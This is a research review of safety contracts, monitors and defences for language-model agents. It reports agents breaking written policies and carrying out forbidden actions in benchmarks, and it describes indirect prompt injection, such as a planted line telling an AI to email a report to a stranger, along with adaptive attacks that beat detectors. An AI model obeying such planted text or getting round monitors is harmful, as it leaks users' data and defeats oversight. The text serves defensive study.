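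Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing library with about a million users, applies this point to AI safety in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks that many papers promise too much. The talk criticizes the proposal to give AI systems a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the specification relative to the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world, and suggests that listing the threats directly might be a better use of the time. The talk's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA-synthesis machines should prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so nobody can yet write "safe for humans" as a condition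 that a program could check.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. This is a problem for verifying the model itself, but not for using a monitor or a proof gate, which never examines the weights. A further argument does apply to monitors and proof gates. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Some tasks will therefore still need another source of safety, even if AI writes the verified software that some people hope will make general AI systems unnecessary.

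### Translating rules into logic

Even when people have written down what they want in English, someone still has to turn it into a formal rule. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck of the field. Between 20 and 29 May 2026, they searched six databases for work since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. They found 71 distinct records, which a single reviewer narrowed to 38 studies.

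In September, they repeated the search, and three of them screened the 37 records it returned. The three agreed well with each other (Fleiss' κ = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). All three accepted ten studies that the first search had missed. All three, including the reviewer who had originally accepted them, also rejected three papers that the review includes, because those papers translate English into logic without involving an agent.

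Dantas and colleagues then graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: poor study design or reporting, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too few studies or tasks. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The two that ended at "Moderate" are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that models write grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. These grades are generous, because GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "Low".

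One of the seven claims is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language keep the intended meaning. Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that gives a model an English description of a puzzle about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms or painting floor tiles. The model must write the starting position and the goal in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. An algorithm then adds every fact that the goal implies and checks whether the result matches a reference, ignoring differences in object names.

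GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and described a solvable problem in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. The 34.2% belongs to Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on the task. The range therefore covers two models from 2024 and is not a margin of error. Many of the mistakes also reflected common PDDL usage. The models repeatedly declared types for the objects, although these domains had no types. Such a file is wrong, but the model may have interpreted the English correctly.

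Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each and let them revise their answers up to twice. The researchers also used 60 problems with quantities, durations and something to minimise. The first figure in each cell of the table is without a worked example in the prompt, and the second is with one.

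| Model | Planetarium problems with the right meaning | Numeric and timed problems that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27%, 42% | 0%, 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93%, 98% | 7%, 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100%, 100% | 25%, 22% |

The small model scored close to the 2024 figures under the same procedure, so the improvement probably comes from better models rather than easier problems. The 24.8% accuracy figure is specific to GPT-4o and does not describe translation in general.

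The low figures for numeric problems are harder to interpret because a translation passes the test only if it states the same facts in the same form as the reference, so a different but equally good encoding fails. On another set of puzzles with the same strict test, GPT-5.5's score rose from 67% to 98% after seeing one example, presumably because it picked up the reference's conventions (Opus 4.7's rose only from 61% to 67%). A planner could solve nearly all of the two stronger models' numeric problems, and a language model judging them against the English accepted nearly all of them too. But when Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the judge's verdicts by hand in their main experiments, they agreed with only 13. So nobody knows how many of the numeric translations are faithful, which matters because contracts are full of limits and deadlines.

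Planning problems also differ from contracts because they describe a task, not a rule for behaviour. The temporal logic that ContrAgent uses is a closer match, and results on translating requirements into it are mixed. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. For instance, it read "unless" as "not" when the engineers meant "until this happens". *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised system whose formulas were well formed 93.7% of the time but had the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. The system outperformed general models from 2024. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models are already accurate enough for practical use, although they often reversed the direction of an "if" in one requirement.

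Reversing an implication is an easy mistake to make, and a serious one. Take the rule "a refund needs a manager's approval". The correct formula is G(refund → approved), meaning that whenever a refund happens, an approval exists. The reversed formula, G(approved → refund), lets the agent pay refunds that nobody has approved and makes it pay one whenever an approval exists. Both formulas are consistent, so ContrAgent's automatic tests would accept either. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out that in planning problems, too, a translation can weaken the goal or drop a constraint and still pass a solver. ContrAgent relies on a human reviewer to catch such errors, and Xiao and colleagues leave fully automatic translation to future work.

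### Rules that nobody wrote

Even a perfect translation contains only the rules in the original text. In ContrAgent's appendix, Xiao and colleagues measured how much a library of contracts can miss by replaying 5,435 unsafe runs from SOPBench, by agents built on 23 models. Their contracts flagged 75.1% of the runs. To check whether the monitor had misread events, they gave it perfect information about the most influential predicate, whether the task's main action had succeeded, and the share rose to 75.4%. They conclude that the monitor was reading the runs correctly and that the remaining quarter violated conditions that no contract in the library covered.

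A company that starts from an ordinary staff handbook, and not from procedures as structured as SOPBench's, would probably miss more.

The share of unsafe runs that the contracts caught also varied between models. It was between 74% and 81% for the ten models with more than 300 unsafe runs in the sample, 64% for GPT-4.1, which had 179, and 56% for DeepSeek-R1, which had 73. A model that breaks fewer rules may avoid simple violations, such as exceeding a stated limit, and commit mostly those that the contract writers also overlooked. But the contracts caught all 14 of GPT-5's unsafe runs and 39 of the 42 from GPT-5-mini, so the pattern isn't uniform.

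The lowest figure, 55% of 95 unsafe runs, is for gemini-2.5-flash, which reached 98% safety under the same kind of contracts in the live experiment. The unguarded agent in that experiment carried out the forbidden action on about two thirds of the forbidden tasks, so most of the violations may have been simple ones. The 98% is therefore a poor guide to how well the contracts would work with an agent that already avoids obvious mistakes.

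Some harmful behaviour does not show up in tool calls. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent conversations that people have labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe conversations, and 97% of those it flagged were unsafe. According to Xiao and colleagues, the unsafe ones it missed depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote.

### The letter of a contract

A contract can also contain a rule that its writers would not have insisted on. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, where agents serve customers in three domains under a written policy. They turned the policies into 37 rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. They counted a task as a joint success only if the agent got the right outcome on all four attempts and broke none of the rules.

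Judged by outcomes alone, Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain, but its joint success was 0% in all three domains. Nearly all of this difference came from one rule, which forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs with a correct outcome. When Xiao and colleagues left this rule out, joint success rose to 59%, 26% and 19%.

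The 0% is correct under the written policy, but it would mislead anyone choosing an agent for a help desk. An agent that writes "I'll look that up" while it looks up an order has broken the rule, but it's hard to see how this harms the customer. The rule probably exists to keep the exchange's format simple. ContrAgent still returns FAIL, the same verdict it would return for a refund to the wrong person. Counts of procedural violations, including the 48 of 58 runs in *Willful Disobedience*, are hard to interpret without knowing which rules the agents broke.

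Deleting the rule isn't a general solution, because anyone can improve an agent's score by removing the clauses it breaks. Justifying the deletion requires knowing what the rule was for, which the formula doesn't record. In the telecom domain, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. This is also only a matter of order, but an agent that skips the lookup may have reached the right outcome by luck. A program can't determine which of the two rules matters more. Bhardwaj's distinction between hard and soft constraints lets authors record their judgement, provided they make it before seeing the results.

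The replay probably overstates the practical problem, since Claude never received a message telling it to separate the text from the tool call. With a live monitor, it might have complied using one more turn. The 37 rules are also too lenient, because they omit every part of the policy that depends on facts in the company's database. An agent could obey all of them and still refund a customer who wasn't entitled to it.

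### How far the objections hold

The claim that learned components have no specification is too broad. For some tasks, people can state exactly what counts as a correct answer but can't write a program that finds one. Proving a theorem in Lean is an example, since a short program can check the proof however the model found it. A learned component that does such a task can have a complete contract.

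For other tasks, engineers can reply that partial contracts are normal. The voltage regulator's contract covers its output voltage but not its noise or heat, and people still build reliable circuits with it. A contract can also start from what the rest of the system needs. Nobody can write down which pixels show an aeroplane to the right of the centre line, but Păsăreanu and colleagues could calculate which of TaxiNet's estimates would keep the plane on the taxiway. This method needs a model of what happens after the component produces its output, which exists for refunds and steering but not for the effect of a summary on its reader. The sceptics are therefore right about clauses like G6, and for many language-model agents those clauses describe most of what makes the agent valuable.

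A partial contract can limit the damage when the model's judgement is wrong. If a monitor allows one refund per order and at most $42 per refund, the company can't lose more than $42 on any order, even if the agent misreads every letter it receives. Nobody has to specify which customers deserve a refund. This works when the agent can only do harm through something a program can count or block, such as money or passports. It works less well for DNA synthesis, because blocking the sequences on a list of known pathogens would not stop someone from making a new one.

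"Changing anything changes everything" holds for clauses that depend on the model's behaviour, such as faithfulness, so a team has to measure those again after each change. It doesn't hold for clauses that a monitor enforces. Xiao and colleagues used the same library for all 23 models on SOPBench, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 models and at most 4.5% for the other four.

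Smith's and Jackson's objection remains valid, and careful advocates of contracts accept it. Ciliberto and colleagues write that enforcing the clauses can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong. They propose reusing work that people have already reviewed. Payments, bookings and access to documents come up in many contracts, so experts can check a template once, along with a module that contains the tools, their models and the conditions under which the guarantees hold. Contracts with different budgets and goals could then use the same payment module.

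Reusing templates makes careful review practical, but a clause missing from a template is missing from every contract that uses it. Once somebody notices the gap, correcting the template can fix them all. Better translation won't fill such gaps, because a perfect translation of a policy reproduces its omissions. The quarter of unsafe runs that ContrAgent missed is therefore stronger evidence for the sceptics than the 24.8% that Dantas and colleagues cite.

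## When the assumption about the input fails

Even a well-written clause binds a component only while its assumption holds. The summariser's contract assumes that no document contains hostile instructions (A5). Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's report, and someone has added a line telling AI systems to email the report's contents to an outside address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, without ever talking to the agent.

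Under a single contract (A, G), an agent that ignores the line and an agent that obeys it both satisfy M ∩ A ⊆ G when A fails, because the condition only restricts behavior where A holds. The contract then no longer requires messages to go only to the user, although this is the case the user wanted the guarantee for.

Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading of a contract helps only a little. It requires the guarantee to hold for one step longer than the assumption, so the agent is bound until about the moment it reads the input that violates the assumption, but not afterwards. Measuring the probability of the guarantee given the assumption, P(G | A), doesn't cover the agent's later behavior either, because it counts only the runs in which the assumption held.

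### Checking the document on arrival

The harness can reject a document that is too long or that the user isn't allowed to read. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

A5 is much harder to check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares injected instructions with the older problem of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the visitor's text. This works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so checking A5 requires a judge, usually another model trained to detect injected instructions.

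Such detectors often do well against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some were meant to stop injections and others to stop users from persuading a model to break its own rules. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these included two widely used detectors, PromptGuard and Model Armor. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another 2025 test in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight injection defences.

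Some results are better. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports low error rates for its own detector under adaptive attack, but only from one automated method. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest with adaptive attackers, detectors blocked many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A detector can therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, but these results don't show that A5 holds.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an adaptive attacker against Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, who succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A rate measured on single attempts would therefore badly understate the risk from an attacker who can retry. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets were evidently much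 harder than others.

Detectors can also reject too much. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in on a checkout page. They then ran the tasks with and without attacks. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
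| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.9% |

PromptGuard2 missed most of the attacks that worked without it. The other two detectors stopped nearly all of them, but largely by preventing the agent from doing its job. A summariser has less need than that agent to follow instructions in its documents, but it may have to report them, so a detector that deletes every instruction would leave little of a manual to summarise.

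The designer could replace A5 with the assumption "the detector has accepted the document", which a program can check. But the agent would then have to meet its guarantees on every hostile document the detector misses.

The opposite approach is to check the guarantee. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets in its prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that worked used ordinary code to inspect each reply before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Looking for a known secret in a reply is easier than deciding whether a text is hostile.

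### Guaranteeing less, whatever the document says

A designer can also drop A5 and guarantee only what holds for every document. Suppose the harness gives the agent a single tool, which opens the documents that the user has named and may read. The harness itself shows the agent's final text to that user. The contract is now

A: true (any document at all)

G: every tool call in τ is read(d) with d ∈ D

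The agent can't break this guarantee, because it has no tool for sending anything. A hostile document may make the agent read the same file twice or write nonsense, but it can't make the agent contact a stranger. The harness can also enforce the limits on length and tokens.

The new contract assumes less than the old one but also guarantees less, so it isn't a refinement. Any component that relied on the summary being faithful can no longer do so. A separate contract for faithfulness would still assume A5, so it would guarantee nothing under attack.

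Instructions hidden in the input can therefore still corrupt the summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that instructs the model to produce an empty summary. A false summary could do more harm because the user may act on it, for instance by paying an invoice that the agent could not pay itself.

The guarantee also protects the user only if reading has no effect on anything else. This is probably true of a company's own document store, but outsiders may be able to observe a web search, as Costa and colleagues point out.

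Many agents would be useless under such a contract. If a user wants an agent to turn meeting requests in an inbox into calendar entries, the agent has to act on what it reads.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control, an established technique in computer security, allows an agent to act on untrusted text while limiting that text's influence on its actions. The harness labels every piece of data. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks how secret it is, for example by listing its permitted readers. Data derived from several sources is subject to the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document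 is.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses these labels and splits the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program, which for "summarise the report and send it to Julie" might be

text := read(report)

summary := ask_second_model("Summarise this", text)

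send(Julie, summary)

The second model has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks each call against a policy. Only the second model reads the planted line, so the line can change the value of a variable but can't give the planning model instructions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Here it could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a message to a stranger. If the program has branches, the report may affect which one runs, but the planning model wrote them all before anything read the report.

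Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system, Fides. Its planner chooses each step after seeing the previous results, but the system replaces untrusted results with variable names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also ask a model without tools a question about the contents that has a fixed set of answers. To fill the calendar, the planner only needs to learn whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can still cause a false entry but can't send the planner new instructions through a yes-or-no answer.

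Fides was tested with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the set of office tasks with planted instructions. The completion rates below are simple averages over the benchmark's four settings. "Policy checks" are rules that block a call if its labels are wrong.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides, without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
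| Fides, with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks with either planner, and hiding the untrusted data recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger model, Fides's advantage over the ordinary planner under policy checks rose from 8 points to 16. The counts of zero successful attacks exclude attacks that only changed a text, which Costa and colleagues did not consider real injections. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This labelling isolates the effect of the mechanism, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

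CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less on this benchmark. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of the tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, against 84% without a defence, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. On the tasks in *AgentDyn*, however, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed nothing with any of four models. The test's design almost guarantees this zero, because every task depends on an instruction that the agent finds along the way, and CaMeL fixes its program in advance. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. The two results are therefore extremes, and how much CaMeL would reduce task completion for a given company depends on how often its agents must change their plans.

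CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to every agent in a system for managing industrial equipment. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures in their experiments happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data.

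Few researchers have tried adaptive attacks on defences of this type. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such defences, attacked Progent, which checks tool calls against rules written by a language model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack designed to mislead the model that writes the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent also cut task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. They tried only one handmade adaptive attack and acknowledge that it may have been weak.

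If a system tracks the origin of data, its contract can assume that documents are labeled correctly instead of assuming that they are harmless. This is a better assumption because the operator controls the labels and the attacker usually doesn't. Labels can still be wrong, as when a user pastes part of a hostile web page into a request and the system treats it as the user's own words. Labels can also miss indirect leaks. Fides, for example, doesn't prevent an observer from learning something from the order of the agent's tool calls.

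### Replaying recorded attacks

ContrAgent can enforce a simpler rule about where values come from, without changing the agent or scanning for hostile text. Xiao and colleagues tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models. Their contracts treat a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool result and the user hadn't mentioned it. The monitor blocks a call with outside effects if its target, such as the recipient of an email, is untrusted and not among the task's legitimate targets.

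Across all models, ContrAgent lowered the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A detector that comes with the benchmark lowered the attack success rate further, to 7.95%, but reduced completion to 41.9%. A filter that removes unnecessary tools at the start did better than ContrAgent here, with a 6.84% attack success rate and the same 71.8% completion rate. But on *AgentDyn* tasks, where the agent can't know at the start which tools it will need, the filter reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53.3% to 8.3%.

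The 5.3% depends on information that a real monitor might not have. Xiao and colleagues took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's record of what a correct solution does. A company could supply a similar list, such as its approved suppliers, for routine work but not for every request. A second version of the contracts reached 1.7%, but it was learned from the same attacks used to score it, so this figure doesn't measure how well it handles new attacks.

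The experiment also stops at the first blocked call, recording the attack as prevented and the task as failed. A live agent might recover and finish the task, or it might follow the planted instruction in some other way.

In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others achieved their aim through the text of its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values, so the monitor found no untrusted target. For example, an agent might cancel a real meeting. A better list of targets would not stop either kind of attack. Attacks of the first kind are also the ones that remain when the summariser can only read.

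### Letting the guarantee weaken gradually

Bensalem and colleagues object to the all-or-nothing character of the classical definition. They propose contracts that tolerate a violation of the assumption up to some size ε, with the guarantee weakening at most in proportion. One way to write this is

dist(input, A) ≤ ε → dist(output, G) ≤ k·ε

where dist measures how far a behaviour is from satisfying a condition, and k is a fixed number.

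This works well for time. The summariser assumes that each reading returns within 60 seconds and guarantees a message within 600. Suppose the document store is slow and each reading takes up to 70 seconds. A tolerant contract with ε = 10 and k = 3 could require the message within 630 seconds instead of releasing the agent from its guarantee altogether. The extra 30 seconds allow for three readings that are each 10 seconds late.

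For A5, the designer would need to measure how far a document with a planted instruction is from a harmless one. Counting changed characters doesn't work, because a planted 60-character line changes a 30,000-character report by only 0.2% yet may redirect the whole run. A French translation should keep the meaning even though it changes nearly every word. The measure would have to compare meanings, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has one suited to what language models read and write. Existing methods can certify that a model tolerates a certain number of altered tokens, but that number doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed.

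Even with a perfect measure of meaning, a tolerant contract would work only if small changes in the input's meaning caused only small changes in the model's output. Ladner and Althoff's experiments with synonyms in GPT-2 give some reason to doubt that they do. An attacker would also look for the worst input within the tolerance. Tolerant contracts therefore suit slow tools and slightly oversized documents better than hostile inputs.

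### Who is at fault

Suppose the agent obeys the planted line and emails the report to the stranger. Under the single contract, a monitor that could recognise the line would return IDLE, because the environment broke the assumption and the guarantee no longer bound the agent. Under the two separate contracts proposed earlier for the summariser, the verdict on the same trace is FAIL for the contract about recipients, which doesn't assume A5, and IDLE for the contract about faithfulness, which does. Whether the agent appears to be at fault therefore depends on how the clauses are grouped into contracts.

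The report has reached a stranger, whatever the verdict. Xiao and colleagues use the verdicts for diagnosis. The monitor identifies the contract, the action and the side that failed, and an operator then examines the trace to see whether the problem was the agent, the environment or the policy. The verdict doesn't determine who should compensate the user.

"The environment" can't be held responsible for the harm because it isn't a single person. It includes the attacker, who may never be found, the supplier whose report someone altered, and the user who asked for the summary. In Meyer's design by contract, the caller is responsible for a broken precondition, which is fair because the caller can check it first, but the user can't check A5. It would be more reasonable to make each assumption the responsibility of whoever can discharge it. If nobody can, the company that deployed the agent on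 that assumption should be responsible. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties name who is responsible for each condition before signing, which would at least reveal that nobody is willing to accept responsibility for A5.

Without such a rule, a supplier of agents has an incentive to write long assumptions. Each added assumption can turn some FAIL verdicts into IDLE ones, which improves the agent's record without changing its behaviour. A buyer should therefore ask how often each contract was IDLE, as well as how often the agent broke it.

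### What would settle the question

The five views of learned components each need something different to be true when a document is hostile.

| View | What must be true | A test that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor enforces the contract | Serious harm requires a call that a program can recognise, and the labels are correct | Attackers who know the policy try to cause harm through permitted calls |
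| Each action needs a proof | The tool models include every effect of a call, whatever text it carries | An attacker chooses the calls and looks for an effect that the models omit |
| A measured probability is enough | Future attackers succeed about as often as those in the test | A new group of attackers tries to exceed the certified failure rate |
| Verification or training secures the model | The model resists instructions unlike any it met in training | Adaptive attackers make hundreds of attempts on the finished model |
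| The important clauses can't be written | Much of the harm comes from text that people believe | People make decisions from manipulated summaries, with the best available monitor in place |

Fixed benchmarks can't show which of these views is right. With no added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo, which seems to support training. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness, since adaptive attackers in a large competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

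Narisetty and colleagues propose a shared procedure in which the attackers know the defence, and the researchers also record the tasks the agent completes and how often it asks the user for approval. The frequency of these requests matters because a system can appear secure by passing every difficult decision to the user, who may approve a harmful action out of habit.

The guarantees of monitors and proof gates are supposed to hold for any model, so researchers could test them even more strictly by replacing the model with an attacker who chooses every tool call. If the attacker can break a clause, the guarantee depended on the model's good behaviour.

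## Whether the guarantees of separate agents combine

In the refund example, the two agents' contracts combined into an exact contract for the pair, under which no refund exceeds the order. Contracts for language-model agents can still be combined this way if programs enforce both guarantees, because the guarantees then don't depend on what the models do. Clauses that depend on the model usually hold only some of the time, so the pair's reliability depends on whether the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

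### Four conditions for a handoff

Bhardwaj's framework includes a theorem about chains, in which agent A passes its work to agent B. The theorem first covers agents that always meet their contracts, and it has four conditions:

- C1, interface compatibility: B accepts the type of output that A produces.
- C2, assumption discharge: A's postcondition, together with a stated condition on the handoff, implies B's precondition.
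- C3, governance consistency: B's rules forbid nothing that A's rules allow.
- C4, recovery independence: B's precondition still holds after A has recovered from a violation.

If all four hold, the chain satisfies a combined contract with A's precondition, both agents' constraints, and the condition on the handoff.

C1 and C2 come from the classical theory. The refund pair meets them because the extraction agent passes a number between 0 and 500, which is what the refund agent assumes. C4 applies to agents that repair their own mistakes. Suppose the extraction agent responds to a failed check by returning "amount unclear". That may be a sensible recovery, but the refund agent's precondition requires a number, so C4 fails until the designer extends that precondition to cover the message.

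C3 doesn't suit teams that divide up permissions. If the extraction agent may read customers' letters and the refund agent may not, C3 fails, although this division is good security practice. C3 can also hold when the combined contract makes no sense. Suppose the extraction agent's rules forbid all payments, and the refund agent's rules forbid only payments above $500. C3 holds because the refund agent's rules forbid nothing that the extraction agent's rules allow. But the combined contract contains both sets of rules, so, read literally, it forbids every refund. Both problems disappear if each rule applies only to a named agent, as Jones's guarantee conditions do.

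Bhardwaj's software library doesn't check any of these conditions. The developer who joins two contracts has to establish them.

### A fifth condition for probabilities

For agents that sometimes fail, Bhardwaj multiplies probabilities. If A meets its contract with probability p_A, B with probability p_B, and the handoff succeeds with probability p_h, then the chain meets the combined contract with probability

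p ≥ p_A · p_B · p_h

If five agents each succeed with probability 0.95, and the four handoffs between them each succeed with probability 0.98, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.71, assuming failures are independent. A chain of agents that each seem reliable can fail more than a quarter of the time.

The product requires a fifth condition, C5, called conditional independence. Let E_A, E_B and E_h be the events that A meets its contract, that B does, and that the handoff succeeds. C5 is

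P(E_B | E_A ∩ E_h) = P(E_B | E_h)

In words, once B has received a proper input, knowing whether A met its contract doesn't change the probability that B will.

Bhardwaj's first paper states that agents on separate instances of a model satisfy C5. That would be true if failures came only from the model's random choices, which each instance makes separately. But some tasks are harder than others, so separate instances can fail on the same ones. For example, if a model can't read one letter in ten and handles the rest correctly, two copies of it each fail 10% of the time, always on the same letters.

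If p_B holds for each permitted input separately, as in Klukas and Neary's contracts, the product doesn't need C5, because p_B already allows for the hardest input. Such a contract is much harder to test, though.

### Testing two copies of one model

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues published a test of C5. They ran 18,000 missions, each a handoff between two agents on a task such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist. A program scored every result, so mistakes by a judge could not make the agents' failures look connected. Before collecting the results, they recorded their hypotheses, sample sizes and planned analysis in their own code repository.

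The first agent was always Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second was either another copy of Mistral Small, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pair ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
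| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions. The actual figure was 36.3%.

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 means no association. The odds ratio is a fairer comparison than the share in the previous column, because Ministral 8B is a weaker model and its many solo failures lower that share. By this measure, using a different model weakened the association significantly. The difference between Ministral and Gemma was not significant, so using a different company's model had no detectable further effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they had planned to use another measure and chose the odds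 ratio after seeing the data. The advantage of a different model holds on all five measures they report.

In a handoff, agents can also fail together because the first agent's mistake spoils the second agent's input. The researchers therefore ran smaller tests in which the agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Failures were again most strongly associated between two copies of one model, so spoiled inputs can't be the whole explanation. Using models from different companies had inconsistent effects across these tests.

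Gemma shares no weights with Mistral Small, yet most of their failures coincided. Some of the six kinds of task were probably hard for every model. The experiment also limited each reply to 160 tokens, and if that was too short for some tasks, every model would have failed on them. The test is therefore strong evidence against C5, but weaker evidence about how much of the overlap comes from sharing a model. The two substitutes also differed from Mistral Small in ability, and none of the three was a frontier model.

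Bhardwaj created the framework, led the test, and is affiliated with Qualixar, which developed the library that the paper evaluates. But the main result contradicts Bhardwaj's earlier statement about separate instances, so bias towards the framework is unlikely to explain it.

A much smaller experiment had a different outcome. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), agents extracted hazard codes for chemical substances and voted on the answer. If failures were independent, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B would both have failed in about three runs, but they never failed together. Gemini's failures all came from one of the seven substances and Qwen's from three others. The paper calls this weak evidence, because the two models' failing substances had a 4/7 probability of not overlapping by chance. The vote still corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single agent, so redundancy can work well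 when agents fail on different inputs.

### When multiplication is cautious and when it is dangerous

The consequences of a false C5 depend on how the system uses its agents. In a chain, every agent has to succeed. For two agents with success probabilities p₁ and p₂,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

where c is the covariance of their successes, which is positive if they tend to succeed on the same tasks. The product is then too low. For the two copies of Mistral Small, it predicts that both succeed on 38.1% of missions, but they did so on 59.7%. Bhardwaj's first paper has this the wrong way round, because it calls the product "optimistic" for agents that share a model.

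Redundant agents are different, because the system is safe as long as one of them succeeds. The relevant probability is

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

with the same c. Here the product makes the system look safer than it is.

Suppose two reviewers check every refund, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If they miss them independently, both miss 1%. Now suppose their misses overlap by 90%, as the failures of the two copies did. If x is the share that both miss, then 0.2 − x is the share that at least one misses, so

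x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x)

which gives x ≈ 0.095. The second reviewer reduces the share of faulty refunds that get through from 10% to 9.5%, not to 1%. Something similar probably happened in Huyut's simulated bank, where having a second copy of the model review each action didn't help with miscounted days.

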